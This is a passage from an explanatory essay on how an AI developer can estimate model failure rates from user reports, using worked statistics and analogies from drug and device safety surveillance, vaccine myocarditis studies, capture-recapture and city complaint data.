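A single well-documented report can be better evidence than a high ratio. The woman whose platelets fell each time she took quinine gave her doctors good reason to blame the drug, without any comparison group. A single report is also stronger evidence if the event seldom happens without a drug. Drug safety specialists keep lists of *designated medical events*, which are rare, serious and often caused by drugs, such as torsade de pointes, a dangerous heart rhythm. One case of it in a patient on a new drug is suspicious, whereas one heart attack in an elderly patient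 is weak evidence against a drug. *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* cites a review that found that about two thirds of the FDA's major safety actions in 2009 relied on spontaneous case reports.

In AI, a saved case can be even stronger evidence. When the welfare office reruns the mother's question 100 times and gets 41 wrong answers, it has shown that the fault exists, even if no other operator ever reports it. Under the usual thresholds, the fault would be ignored until there were three reports.

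They might also miss the failure after three hundred reports. Disproportionality analysis can only compare existing categories, and if staff file the mother's case under "wrong answer", it will be grouped with thousands of unrelated mistakes. Somebody has to read the reports and notice that several involve an overlooked exception before anyone can count them. Software that sorts text into clusters, as Clio does with chats, could suggest new categories for a person to check.

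### Triage when there are too many reports to read

When there are few enough reports, people read all of them. *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* describes pharmacists who assess reports case by case and rank possible signals by frequency, severity, effect on public health and whether anything can be done. The WHO database received more than 2.7 million new reports in 2019, so its analysts need statistics to choose what to read first. Reviewers then check whether each flagged reaction is already on the drug's label, and whether the reports are detailed and similar enough to suggest a common cause.

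An AI developer could combine the two approaches. Suppose it receives 3,000 reports a month and has staff to read 400. They might read all 60 that describe serious harm on the day they arrive, regardless of the statistics. If the month's screen produces 15 flags with 12 reports each, staff would read those 180 as well. The remaining 160 could be a random sample of everything else, which gives staff a chance to notice failures that fit no category. Software could also rerun every saved case and move those that fail repeatedly to the front of the queue.

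The threshold for a flag should depend on the staff available. According to *Advancing regulatory science, advancing regulatory practice*, researchers in PROTECT, a European project, concluded that analysts can choose a formula mainly for convenience. They also concluded that analysts should set the threshold by weighing early detection against the number of flags and the resources to follow them up. If flags took up all 400 places, the developer could raise the threshold, but would then find some failures later.

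## From report counts to failure rates

Once a developer has confirmed a fault, it needs to know how often the fault occurs. An error in one task in a hundred is more likely to justify withdrawing a model version than an error in one task in ten million.

The simple equation given earlier, in which the number of reports equals exposure × failure rate × reporting fraction, leaves out reports of failures that never happened. A fuller version is

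expected reports = N[λp + (1 − λ)f]

where

- N is the number of comparable tasks
- λ (lambda) is the failure rate
- p is the reporting fraction
- f is the false-report rate, the share of successful tasks that somebody reports as failures

Of the N tasks, Nλ fail, and people report a fraction p of those. The other N(1 − λ) succeed, and people wrongly report a fraction f of them. For example, a model that runs 10 million tasks and fails in 20 per million has 200 failures. If people report 6% of the failures and wrongly report one in 10 million successful tasks, the developer should expect 12 real reports and one false one. The actual total will vary around 13 by chance. The equation counts each failure at most once, so the developer has to merge duplicate reports before using it.

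### Why a count can't give a rate

Even without false reports, very different failure rates can produce the same count. In 10 million tasks, each of these combinations leads to 12 expected reports:

| Failures per million tasks | Failures | Reporting fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 24 | 50% |
| 24 | 240 | 5% |
| 240 | 2,400 | 0.5% |

The equation contains λ and p only as a product, so a tenfold rise in one cancels a tenfold fall in the other. Chance variation doesn't distinguish the three cases either, because when failures are rare, the count varies around 12 in practically the same way in each. Waiting for more reports wouldn't help, because after another 10 million tasks the developer would expect 24 reports in every case.

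The FDA's page for its public drug data states, "Rates of occurrence cannot be established with reports." The FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* also rules out using device reports to judge whether a rate has changed or to compare devices. It cites underreporting, inaccurate reports, missing proof that the device caused the event, and missing information about how often people use the device.

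An AI developer can often count tasks, but it has to leave out tasks where the failure could not occur. If only one in a hundred of the 10 million tasks involves an eligibility rule, a rate of overlooked exceptions calculated from all 10 million is a hundred times too low.

The number of reports can be misleading. One record in the FDA's device database may summarise many events, so an analyst has to count events rather than records. Some events are also missing. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) covers a study that found an undercount of at least 12,000 adverse events. The researchers said the FDA had allowed some companies to send incomplete, inaccurate and delayed information.

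### When nobody has reported a failure

An empty file still sets a limit on the failure rate, provided the developer can say how low the reporting fraction might be. If the expected number of reports is 3, the chance of receiving none is e⁻³, or about 5%. A rate that would produce more than 3 expected reports is therefore hard to reconcile with an empty file, and the 95% upper limit is

λ ≤ 3/(Np)

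If 10 million tasks produce no reports, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10 million, assuming people report every failure. If they report 6% of failures, the median for drug reactions, the limit is 5 in a million, or up to 50 unreported failures in those 10 million tasks. If they report only 0.006%, as Contreras-Salinas and colleagues estimated for a glaucoma medicine, the limit is one in 200, or up to 50,000 unreported failures.

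False reports do not weaken this limit, because they can only add to the count. A more serious risk is using the wrong reporting fraction. If ten operators each run a million tasks, and nine report half their failures while the tenth reports none, the average reporting fraction is 45%. But if the fault appears only with the tenth operator's search tool, the relevant fraction is zero, and the absence of reports sets no limit. The developer needs a minimum for p that holds wherever the failure could occur.

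### Twelve reports in ten million tasks

Suppose instead that the developer receives 12 reports, all genuine. Allowing for chance, the true average could plausibly be anything from 6.2 to 21.0 (the 95% interval for a count of 12). Dividing these figures by Np gives failure rates.

| Reporting fraction | Best estimate, failures per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.4 | 1.2 to 4.2 |
| 6% | 20 | 10 to 35 |
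| 2% | 60 | 31 to 105 |

If the developer knows only that the reporting fraction is between 2% and 50%, the failure rate could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 105 per million. Chance accounts for a factor of about 3.4 in this range and the reporting fraction for a factor of 25. A hundred times as much data, with 1,200 reports in a billion tasks, would almost eliminate the uncertainty due to chance, but the range would still run from 2.3 to 63 per million, so the developer would gain much more from narrowing down the reporting fraction.

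Even a wide range can be enough for a decision. Suppose the developer would withdraw the version only at more than 1,000 failures per million. If it is confident that people report at least 2% of failures, the 12 reports are no reason to withdraw it. If the developer has promised fewer than one failure per million, it has probably broken that promise.

A developer should also be careful about applying the reporting fraction for one kind of failure to another. In the data of Contreras-Salinas and colleagues, eye irritation made up 76 of the 94 reactions that patients mentioned by phone, but only 19 of the 75 reactions in spontaneous reports. Allowing for the doses involved, people were about one twelfth as likely to report irritation as other reactions to the same medicine, so the average fraction would be wrong for both.

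### Reports of failures that did not happen

At a false-report rate (f) of one in a million, 10 million tasks would produce an expected 10 false reports, which could explain ten of the twelve received. Even if the model never failed, the developer would have about a 30% chance of receiving 12 or more reports. If f could be anywhere from zero to one in a million, the range for the failure rate widens to between 0 and 105 per million.

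False reports matter more when failures are rarer. With a reporting fraction of 6% and a false-report rate of one per million tasks, false reports outnumber real ones whenever the model fails in fewer than about 17 tasks per million. This is a problem for AI products because end users may complain about correct answers they dislike. For example, if the benefits adviser correctly tells a man that he doesn't qualify, he may report an error in good faith.

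Drug regulators have a related difficulty with illnesses that are common even among people who don't take the drug. In a presentation on its drug database, the FDA describes the data as less useful for events with a high background rate.

A developer can reduce the problem by checking the reports. If reruns and the operators' records confirm 8 of the 12, at least 8 of the 10 million tasks failed, whatever the reporting fraction, so the failure rate for the period was at least 0.8 per million. The four unconfirmed reports may also be real, because a rare failure may not reappear in a rerun.

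### Comparing a group with the average

Many decisions depend less on the failure rate itself than on whether some group of users has more failures than others. Answering that question requires a weaker assumption than estimating the rate does. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) divide the group's share of all reports by its share of all users. A group that makes up 4% of users but sends 7% of reports is over-represented by a factor of 1.75.

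They then define the *report-to-incidence ratio* as the number of reports divided by the number of people who were harmed. It includes false reports, so it combines p and f in one figure. A group can be over-represented because it suffers more harm, because it sends more reports for the same amount of harm, or both:

over-representation = relative risk × (group's report-to-incidence ratio ÷ average ratio)

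Relative risk here means the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. If the group is over-represented by at least β (beta), and its report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the average, then

relative risk ≥ β/b

Suppose products that apply eligibility rules account for 4% of an AI developer's tasks and 7% of its reports, which is 1.75 times their share of tasks. If they generate at most 25% more reports per failure than the average product, their relative risk is at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4, meaning they fail at least 40% more often than average. This holds whether people report half of all failures or one in a thousand, because a general reluctance to report reduces reports per failure by the same proportion for these products and the average product.

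This comparison uses exposure, which disproportionality analysis does not, and the two methods can give different results. In the earlier example, the new version had a ratio of 4.8 for overlooked exceptions. It accounted for one sixth of the reports of overlooked exceptions, but it also handled one sixth of the tasks, so it was not over-represented.

The conclusion is reliable only if the value of b is accurate, and b can't be determined from the reports. Reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome after the swine flu vaccine, for example, were 3.6 times as frequent per dose for men in the US military as for civilian men. If operators' readiness to report differed that much, the developer would need a factor above 3.6 to conclude that a group was worse off than average, so a factor of 1.75 would not be enough.

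Dai and colleagues also show how to get a minimum failure rate for the group from stronger assumptions. Their formula amounts to solving the basic equation for λ:

λ = (R − f)/(p − f)

where R is the number of reports per task in the group. In their example, harmed members of a group report twice as often as the average person in the whole population, and unharmed members report exactly as often as that average. If the group is over-represented by a factor of 1.5, half its members must have suffered harm.

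That alarming result assumes that harmed people are only twice as likely to report as the average person. With 12 reports in 10 million tasks and a reporting fraction of 6%, a failed task is 50,000 times as likely to lead to a report as the average task. If the false-report rate is one per million tasks, a group over-represented by a factor of 1.5 has about 13 failures per million tasks. The same over-representation can therefore occur with a failure rate of 50% or 0.001%, depending on how people report.

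### Checking after every report

A developer would want to repeat this comparison as reports arrive, but an ordinary significance test is designed to be run once. If staff test after every report and stop at the first positive result, the chance of a false alarm will be far higher than the stated 5%. Dai and colleagues use sequential tests, which limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often staff test.

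One of these tests works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and, before each report arrives, bets that it will come from a particular group. The odds are set so that the gambler can expect to make money only if the group is over-represented by more than β, so a large fortune is evidence that it is.

Take a group with 10% of all use and set β at 2, so the test asks whether the group sends more than 20% of reports. With a stake of 0.5, each report from the group multiplies the gambler's money by

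1 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.2) = 1.4

and each report from elsewhere multiplies it by

1 + 0.5 × (0 − 0.2) = 0.9

The money tends to dwindle if the group sends 20% of reports, but grows by 26% for every two reports if the group sends half of them. A developer that tests 29 groups and accepts a 10% chance of at least one false alarm would flag a group when its gambler's money reached $290, which is 29 divided by 0.1. That takes about 50 reports at this rate of growth. The actual test adjusts the stake after each report so that the money grows faster when a group sends more than its expected share.

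The other type of test compares a group's report count with a threshold that rises as reports accumulate. One version is guaranteed to stay within its false-alarm limit for any number of reports. The other is faster, but its guarantee is only approximate until there are many reports, so Dai and colleagues required a minimum number before it could raise an alarm.

Dai and colleagues tried the tests on US reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Research since those reports had established that young men were most at risk. They took the reports in order of arrival and divided people into 29 groups by age and sex. With β at 2, the betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. The fast threshold test flagged the young men after 34 reports, on 22 February. With β at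 3, the betting test still needed only 80 reports to flag the young men.

These results show that the tests can detect a large difference quickly. They don't show that anyone would have found the problem on those dates, because the researchers already knew to look at myocarditis. The researchers suggest that early case studies could have led a real analyst to look at it too. Those case studies might also have made doctors more likely to suspect and report the condition in young men, which would raise b. The exposure figures were also partly estimates, since the vaccination data gave totals by age and by sex but not by both together.

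Mortgage data allowed a stricter check because the researchers knew the true rate of harm in each group. They used 2019 applications to three of the largest US lenders and defined harm as denying a loan to someone with low debt relative to income. They sorted applicants into 115 groups by sex, race and age, and simulated three patterns of reporting among unsuccessful applicants. The table gives the betting test's average results over 100 random orderings of the reports.

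| Who reports a denial | Reports before first flag, β = 1.2 | True relative risk of flagged group | Reports before first flag, β = 1.8 | True relative risk of flagged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly people with healthy finances | 638 | 1.70 | 16,425 | 1.98 |
| Everyone | 519 | 1.65 | 9,977 | 1.89 |
| Mostly people with poor finances | 403 | 1.65 | 4,629 | 1.76 |

In every case, the first group flagged was worse off on average, even when most reports came from people who had not suffered the harm. The formula guarantees less than this. In the last row, one group's report-to-incidence ratio was 2.7 times the average, so with β at 1.8 the guaranteed relative risk was only 0.67. The fast threshold test was less reliable. With β at 1.6 and the same reporting pattern, it needed only 271 reports, but the groups it flagged first had an average relative risk of only 1.05.

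Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 made the betting test take 11 to 26 times as many reports, and in one of the 100 orderings behind the top row it hadn't flagged anything after 40,000 reports. Dai and colleagues therefore suggest starting with a low β and raising it later, which their method allows without invalidating the results. They note that groups don't have to be demographic and could be batches of a medicine. A developer could likewise group reports by model version, tool or product type.

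### Comparing versions and dates

A comparison between two versions has the same weakness as one between two groups. If there are no false reports,

ratio of report rates = ratio of failure rates × ratio of reporting fractions

Suppose the old version of a model produced 12 reports in 10 million tasks and the new version produced 30 in the same number. The report rate has risen by a factor of 2.5. The model may be failing 2.5 times as often, or it may be failing as often as before while the share of failures that get reported has risen from 4% to 10%, and we can't tell which from the reports alone.

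If the developer is confident that the reporting fraction changed by no more than a factor of two in either direction, its best estimate of the ratio of failure rates is between 1.25 and 5. The range is wider once chance is included. The 95% interval for the ratio of report rates is 1.3 to 4.9, so the ratio of failure rates could be between 0.6 and 9.8, and the new version might even be slightly better.

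The FDA notes in an older guide to its drug database that publicity and a product's time on the market both affect reporting. A new complaint button can also affect it. If operators get used to a fault and stop reporting it, the developer may believe that an update has fixed it.

Reporting delays also make newer versions look better than they are. The mother in the benefits example did not learn of the error for six months. Reports of errors like hers have had time to arrive for a version launched last year, but few will have arrived for one launched last month. Counting only reports that arrive within, say, 30 days of the task for both versions makes the comparison fairer, although it leaves out failures that take longer to discover.

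A developer can check for a change in reporting by looking at a fault it can count without reports. Its records might show that 4,000 answers broke off mid-sentence in each of two months. If complaints about them rose from 40 to 100, the reporting fraction for that fault went from 1% to 2.5%, which would be enough to explain the rise from 12 to 30. This assumes that people's readiness to report changed equally for both kinds of failure. A button for technical faults, for example, might bring in more complaints about broken answers but no more about overlooked exceptions.

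Trends in public posts are open to the same doubt. In their 2026 paper on individual reporting, Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of a ChatGPT forum on Reddit, where posts about using the model for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. They argue that an analyst could have spotted this almost as it happened, but that without usage data nobody can tell how common such use was or what caused the increase.

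### Estimating the reporting fraction from two searches

Ecologists use a method called *capture-recapture* to count animals. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and later catch a second batch. If a fifth of the second batch carry marks, the marked fish are probably about a fifth of the population.

A developer can treat reports as the first catch and a review of its logs as the second. Say operators have reported 40 distinct flaws in a model, and reviewers who search the logs find 30, of which 6 are among those already reported. Operators had thus reported 6 of the 30, or 20%. If that share holds for all flaws, the total is

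40 ÷ (6/30) = 40 × 30 ÷ 6 = 200

Together, the two searches found 64 flaws, so about 136 would remain unknown. The estimate is rough because it depends on only six flaws that both searches found. The 95% interval for the share reported, 6 out of 30, is 8% to 39%, which puts the total between roughly 100 and 520 flaws.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers are no more likely to find a flaw because somebody has reported it. In practice, some flaws are easier for everyone to notice. Suppose the model really has 40 obvious flaws and 400 subtle ones:

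| | Obvious flaws | Subtle flaws | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number | 40 | 400 | 440 |
| Reported | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Found in logs | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Found both ways | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Estimate | 40 | 400 | 200 |

The searches are independent within each type, and separate estimates give the right answers. But if the developer does not distinguish the two types, it estimates 200 flaws, less than half the true number. Obvious flaws make up most of the overlap, which makes both searches seem more thorough than they are. Estimating each type separately would help, though the estimate of 400 subtle flaws would depend on a single match.

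Dependence can also make the estimate too high. If there are 200 flaws and the reviewers save time by skipping half of those already reported, they might find 27 flaws with an overlap of 3, and the estimate would rise to 360. Poor matching also inflates the estimate. If reviewers fail to recognise that three of their flaws are the same as three in the reports, the overlap falls from 6 to 3 and the estimate doubles.

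The estimate does not include flaws that neither search could find. If neither the operators nor the reviewers know about an exclusion in the rules, both will mistake answers that ignore it for correct ones.

The 20% in this example is the share of flaws that somebody has reported, which can be much higher than the reporting fraction, p. A flaw that causes 1,000 failures has a 99% chance of producing at least one report even if people report only 0.5% of failures. To estimate p, the developer would have to match individual failures between reports and reviews, using an identifier for each conversation. The overlap would usually be tiny. If 1,000 tasks failed, people reported 6% of them and reviewers read a random 1% of all tasks, the expected overlap would be 0.6 failures.

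### Learning from repeat reports

Cities depend on residents to report problems such as fallen trees. A district that sends few reports may have few fallen trees or few people who report them. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) proves that an analyst who discards duplicate reports of the same problem cannot distinguish these possibilities from the remaining reports. The paper uses the duplicates to estimate reporting rates.

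Their method uses the first report only as evidence that the problem exists. It then counts further reports until the city inspects the problem or a fixed time runs out, and divides:

reporting rate = repeat reports ÷ days of observation

If a city observes 100 fallen trees for 10 days each and gets 50 repeat reports, the rate is 50/1,000, or one report per tree every 20 days. The count has to exclude first reports because the data include only trees that someone reported. Assuming the rate was the same before the first report, the average tree lay for 20 days before anyone reported it. A tree that disappeared by itself after 30 days would have had a 78% chance of being reported.

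The length of time over which repeat reports are counted matters as much as their number. Liu and colleagues found that Manhattan residents reported problems to New York's parks department more quickly than Brooklyn residents did, although the department received fewer reports per problem in Manhattan (1.12, compared with 1.67 in Brooklyn). The department typically inspected problems within about two days in Manhattan and nine in Brooklyn, which left less time for repeat reports in Manhattan. Liu and colleagues estimated that the average reporting delay for a typical hazardous tree was 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens.

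Tropical Storm Isaias damaged many trees in New York on 4 August 2020. Because the time of the damage was roughly known, the researchers could test their predictions against actual reporting delays. The correlation was only 0.20 for individual problems, but when they sorted the problems into 30 groups by predicted delay, the correlation between the groups' predicted and actual averages was 0.88. The method therefore seems good for comparing types of problem but poor at predicting how long a particular one will go unreported. The test left out problems that nobody reported within ten days.

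Liu and colleagues suggest that the method could work for software bugs. A flaw in an AI model resembles a pothole in some respects, since many operators may run into it separately and it lasts until the developer fixes it. If a flaw attracts one report every 20 days on average, there is about a 5% chance that nobody will report it while a version runs for 60 days. At one report every 100 days, the chance is 55%. A developer could use these probabilities to judge how many flaws it has yet to hear about.

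But repeat reports of a flaw do not give the reporting fraction. They arrive at a rate of

tasks per day × failures per task × reporting fraction

which again contains λ and p only as a product. A flaw that causes 200 failures a day, of which people report 0.1%, attracts one report every five days. So does a flaw that causes two failures a day, of which people report 10%. The city has less need to separate these factors, because it mainly wants to know how long a fallen tree waits for a report, and it doesn't matter how many people walked past. A developer wants to know how many people received a wrong answer.

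The method's other requirements are also hard to meet for many AI failures:

- Reports must be independent. Operators may discuss a flaw in a forum and then all report it, or see it on a list of known problems and not bother.
- Several parties must be able to encounter the same problem. Liu and colleagues exclude private ones such as bedbugs in a flat. If only one welfare office uses a particular combination of rules and tools, nobody else can send a second report.
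- The developer must link reports of the same flaw and keep them all.

Even for trees, the researchers had to allow for problems that would never get a second report. In their main model, these made up about two thirds of the total. For such problems, the lack of repeat reports gives no information about how readily people report.

Cities can improve on reports by combining them with inspections. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) describes a follow-up by Agostini, Pierson and Garg that used 9.6 million reports from New York and 1 million inspection ratings. The ratings cover fewer places but do not depend on who complains. For an AI developer, a random sample of checked conversations could serve the same purpose.

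### What a developer can conclude from reports

Each conclusion in this table assumes that the developer has merged duplicate reports of the same failure. Conclusions about rates also require a count of comparable tasks.

| Question | What reports can provide | Assumptions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does this failure happen at all? | Yes, if one report is confirmed | The saved case or other records are reliable |
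| What is the lowest possible failure rate for the period? | Confirmed failures ÷ N | None about the reporting fraction |
| How common could a failure be if nobody has reported it? | At most 3/(Np), with 95% confidence | A minimum for p wherever the failure could occur |
| How often does a reported failure happen? | A range, often a wide one | Upper and lower limits for p, and an upper limit for f |
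| Does one group have more failures than average? | A relative risk of at least β/b | A limit on how much more the group reports per failure |
| Did an update change the failure rate? | A range for the ratio of the two rates | A limit on how much p changed, few false reports, and equal time for reports to arrive |
| How many flaws remain unknown? | A capture-recapture estimate | Two independent searches and accurate matching |
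| How long does a flaw go unreported? | An estimate from repeat reports | Independent reporters, a steady reporting rate, and a record of every repeat |
| What exactly is the failure rate? | No answer from reports alone | Values for p and f from another source |

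## Adding active surveillance to obtain real rates

In medicine, active surveillance provides the rates of harm that reports can't. Researchers choose a population whose members they can list, count how many used the product, and search everyone's records for the harm, whether or not a doctor or patient suspected that the product caused it.

### Health records, insurance claims and registries

| System | Exposure | How it finds and confirms cases | Result |
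|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine Safety Datalink | Vaccine doses given to members of certain health systems | Searches for diagnosis codes, then doctors read the patients' records | Cases per million doses, by age, sex and dose |
| Sentinel | Mainly prescriptions that pharmacies dispense to insured patients | Searches for combinations of codes; some studies also check patients' records | Rates among users of a drug, often compared with users of another |
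| Device registry | Every implant of a certain type at the participating hospitals | Hospitals record repeat operations | Share of each model that surgeons had to replace |

The Datalink consists of eight health systems with about 12.5 million members, or 3.6% of the US population. It records doses members receive at pharmacies and nursing homes as well as in the systems' own clinics. Without the outside records, someone who was vaccinated at a pharmacy and then went to the hospital would appear unvaccinated.

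In Sentinel, the FDA's own system, insurers and health systems keep their patients' records on their own computers in a common format. The FDA sends them a program to run, and they usually return only summary counts. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Improving Medical Device Safety Through Better Surveillance* (2012) mentions that researchers used the pilot version to study heart attacks and strokes in patients taking certain Parkinson's drugs. Only one of 34 articles in a collection on the pilot focused on devices.

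Devices are harder to study this way because an insurance claim typically shows that a patient received an artificial hip but not which model. Congress ordered a system of unique device identifiers in 2007. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA's Proposed Medical Device Surveillance System* explains that adding these identifiers to health records, claims and registries would eventually let analysts assess devices in large populations. In 2024 the GAO was still examining the FDA's efforts to establish active surveillance for devices. AI operators can avoid this identification problem by logging the model version used for every task.

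### Myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination

COVID-19 vaccines became available in the United States on 14 December 2020, but doctors took months to recognise that the mRNA vaccines could cause myocarditis. Young men and boys, who are most at risk, were among the last to become eligible. Science News' *The benefits of COVID-19 mRNA vaccines outweigh the risk* reports that on 23 June 2021 health officials put the risk for boys aged 12 to 17 at 56 to 69 cases of heart inflammation per million second doses, and planned to add a warning.

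In *Myocarditis Cases Reported After mRNA-Based COVID-19 Vaccination in the US*, Oster, Shay and colleagues (2022) analysed the reports that VAERS received up to the end of August 2021. Of 1,991 reports of myocarditis, 1,626 met the case definition of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), 208 did not, and 157 had too little information to classify. The researchers then divided the number of cases that began within a week of vaccination by the number of doses given nationwide.

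In *Incidence of Myocarditis/Pericarditis Following mRNA COVID-19 Vaccination Among Children and Younger Adults*, Goddard, Hanson and colleagues (2022) looked for cases without relying on anyone to send a report. They searched the Datalink's emergency and hospital records for codes for myocarditis or pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. Among people aged 5 to 39, who had received 7 million first and second doses, they found 320 possible cases. Doctors read the records of all 320 and confirmed 224, of which 137 had begun within a week of vaccination.

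The table shows both sets of results for boys after a second dose of the Pfizer vaccine, in cases per million doses with 95% intervals.

| Age | Rate from reports | Rate from health records | Reported ÷ measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–15 | 70.7 (61.7–81.1) | 150.5 (102.3–213.6) | 47% |
| 16–17 | 105.9 (91.7–122.3) | 137.1 (75.0–230.1) | 77% |

The reports were enough to show that something was wrong. Oster and colleagues would have expected about 0.5 cases per million boys aged 12 to 15 in an ordinary week, and the reported rate was more than 100 times that. But the reported rate was less than half the rate measured from health records. Its interval is narrow because it rests on millions of doses, yet it lies entirely below the interval from the health records. The reports also suggest that the older boys had a clearly higher risk, while the health records show similar rates in the two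 groups. Differences in reporting could have produced that gap.

The percentages in the last column are rough estimates of the reporting fraction. The Datalink figures include pericarditis and cover another year, and the measured rate for the older boys is based on just 14 cases. The Datalink search would also miss a boy who saw only his family doctor, or whose record said "chest pain".

A search that finds no cases still gives an upper limit on the rate, and that limit doesn't depend on how many people report. The Datalink found no cases among boys aged 5 to 11 after 221,975 first doses. Goddard and colleagues give an upper limit of 13.5 cases per million doses, which is 3 divided by 221,975.

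Myocarditis is unusual because almost everything favoured reporting. US clinicians had a legal duty to report serious events after COVID-19 vaccination. Symptoms usually began within three days of the second dose, so the connection was easy to see, and about 96% of the patients under 30 whose records the CDC had reviewed went to hospital. The condition was also in the news. If a developer applied the 47% reporting rate to an ordinary fault that people report only 6% of the time, it would underestimate the failure rate about eightfold. Publicity can also affect active surveillance, since a doctor who has read about myocarditis is more likely to test for it.

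### A sample of trained hospitals

Searching records works only if they mention the failure. A hospital's billing codes may show a burn but seldom that a warming blanket caused it. An alternative is to recruit a limited number of hospitals, train their staff to notice device problems, and ask them to report everything they find.

After its 1986 survey, GAO recommended a voluntary scheme of this kind, in which a representative sample of hospitals would report directly to manufacturers. Chelimsky, who directed the work, pointed out that other federal agencies had found sampling an efficient way to monitor hazardous technology.

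The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, agreed with the aim but objected to the method. A similar effort in 1980 had never got fully under way because hospitals were reluctant to take part and the department lacked the money to expand it. The department also wanted to see first how well the new reporting duty for manufacturers worked. GAO replied that hospitals now seemed more willing and that a sample might cost little more than the existing system, or even less. GAO dropped the idea when Congress began to consider requiring all hospitals to report.

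The idea returned when that duty produced few useful reports. User facilities sent the FDA about 3,200 reports a year from 1992 to 1995, though the Congressional Budget Office had predicted an extra 40,000. In GAO's 1997 audit, the president of ECRI, a non-profit institute with its own device reporting system, argued for taking reports from a statistical sample of hospitals to reduce duplication and free staff for analysis. A manufacturers' association feared that analysts would apply findings about one company's device to a different one, and noted that hospitals differ in their patients and equipment. A Boston hospital's safety coordinator warned that hospitals outside the sample would stop reporting.

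Later in 1997, Congress told the FDA to replace universal reporting by user facilities with reports from a subset that gave a "representative profile". The FDA set out its plans in *Designing a Medical Device Surveillance Network*, which called for a neutral third party to protect reporters' confidentiality, incentives to take part, little extra work and prompt feedback. It had already tried the approach in a one-year pilot. The Gray Sheet's *FDA Sentinel Program Increases Adverse Event Reporting By User Facilities* records that average reporting rose significantly. (The pilot shared a name with the later Sentinel system but was separate from it.)

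The resulting network, MedSun, began in 2002 and is still running. The FDA (2026) counts more than 300 clinical sites, and FDA's *MedSun Newsletters* lists an issue for December 2026. The general duty to report still applies to all user facilities. According to FDA's *MedSun*, participants are also encouraged to report close calls, and MedSun staff work with each site to understand what happened. In one case in the FDA's (2026) April newsletter, a doctor struggled to insert a pressure catheter into a woman's womb and said she kept having the same trouble with that brand. The hospital had no duty to report the problem because the device did no harm.

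FDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for Office of Management and Budget Review* (2023) estimates that 300 sites each send an average of 18 reports a year. The total of 5,400 is more than all US user facilities sent in a typical year in the early 1990s.

Even so, MedSun can't provide failure rates. Its sites are volunteers rather than a statistical sample, and their reports don't include how often they used each device. MDDI (2005), a trade magazine, reported a plan to replace hospitals that weren't reporting with more active ones. This makes sense for collecting informative cases, but it would bias a rate upwards, because some of the replaced hospitals may have had few failures. The target of 500 hospitals had no statistical basis either. A MedSun official told the magazine, "We really didn't have a good way of picking a number."

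### A panel of AI operators

An AI developer could get a rate from a similar panel if it chose the operators at random and they checked a random sample of their tasks. Like the insurers in Sentinel, they would send the developer counts and keep the transcripts. The welfare office's return for one month might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | 10 February 2026 |
| Eligibility questions answered | 50,000 |
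| Questions drawn at random and checked | 100 |
| Wrong answers | 1 |

At five minutes a question, a caseworker could check 100 answers in about eight hours. Finding one wrong answer among them isn't enough to estimate the welfare office's error rate with much precision, but the developer needs the total for the whole panel.

Operators vary greatly in size, so the developer should make each operator's chance of selection proportional to its number of tasks. An operator with 50,000 tasks would be ten times as likely to join the panel as one with 5,000, but each of its tasks would be only a tenth as likely to be among the 100 checked. Every task then has the same overall chance, and the developer can simply add up the results. (An operator so large that it is certain to be chosen should check more tasks.)

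Suppose 200 operators check 100 tasks each and find 60 failures among the 20,000, a rate of 0.3%. If failures were spread evenly among operators, the 95% interval would be about 0.23% to 0.39%. In practice they will be concentrated among operators with difficult rules or poor instructions, so 100 tasks from one operator are less informative than 100 tasks from 100 operators. Statisticians allow for this with the *design effect*:

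design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of tasks each operator checks, and ρ (rho) measures how alike tasks from the same operator are. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With ρ at 0.01, three panels that each check 20,000 tasks and find 60 failures would have these results:

| Operators | Tasks checked by each | Design effect | Effective sample | 95% interval |
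|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 2.0 | 10,000 | 0.19% to 0.41% |
| 50 | 400 | 5.0 | 4,000 | 0.13% to 0.47% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 11.0 | 1,800 | 0.05% to 0.55% |

It is therefore better to ask a little of many operators than a lot of a few.

The panel also reveals how many failures everyone else reports. Suppose the operators outside it ran 10 million comparable tasks that month and sent 600 genuine reports. At the panel's rate of 0.3%, they had about 30,000 failures, so the reporting fraction is

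600 ÷ (10,000,000 × 0.003) = 2%

Allowing for uncertainty in the 200-operator panel's rate, it is between about 1.5% and 3.2%, about a twofold range, compared with 25-fold in the earlier example.

If the same operators send 900 reports in the next 10 million tasks, the developer can estimate a failure rate of 0.45% without another panel. This assumes the operators are still as likely to report a failure, so the developer should repeat the panel every few months and after any major change, such as a new complaint button. It should leave the panel's reports out of the calculation, because people who have spent a day looking for failures will probably report more of them. It also needs a separate reporting fraction for each broad type of failure.

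### Volunteers, rare failures and mistaken reviewers

A random sample of operators is no longer random if many decline. Suppose only 40% of those invited take part, and they have a failure rate of 0.2%. If those who decline fail three times as often, the true average is 0.44%. Inviting more operators would narrow the confidence interval around 0.2% without moving the estimate closer to 0.44%. Operators with spare staff are the most likely to accept, and they may also have the best instructions and the fewest failures.

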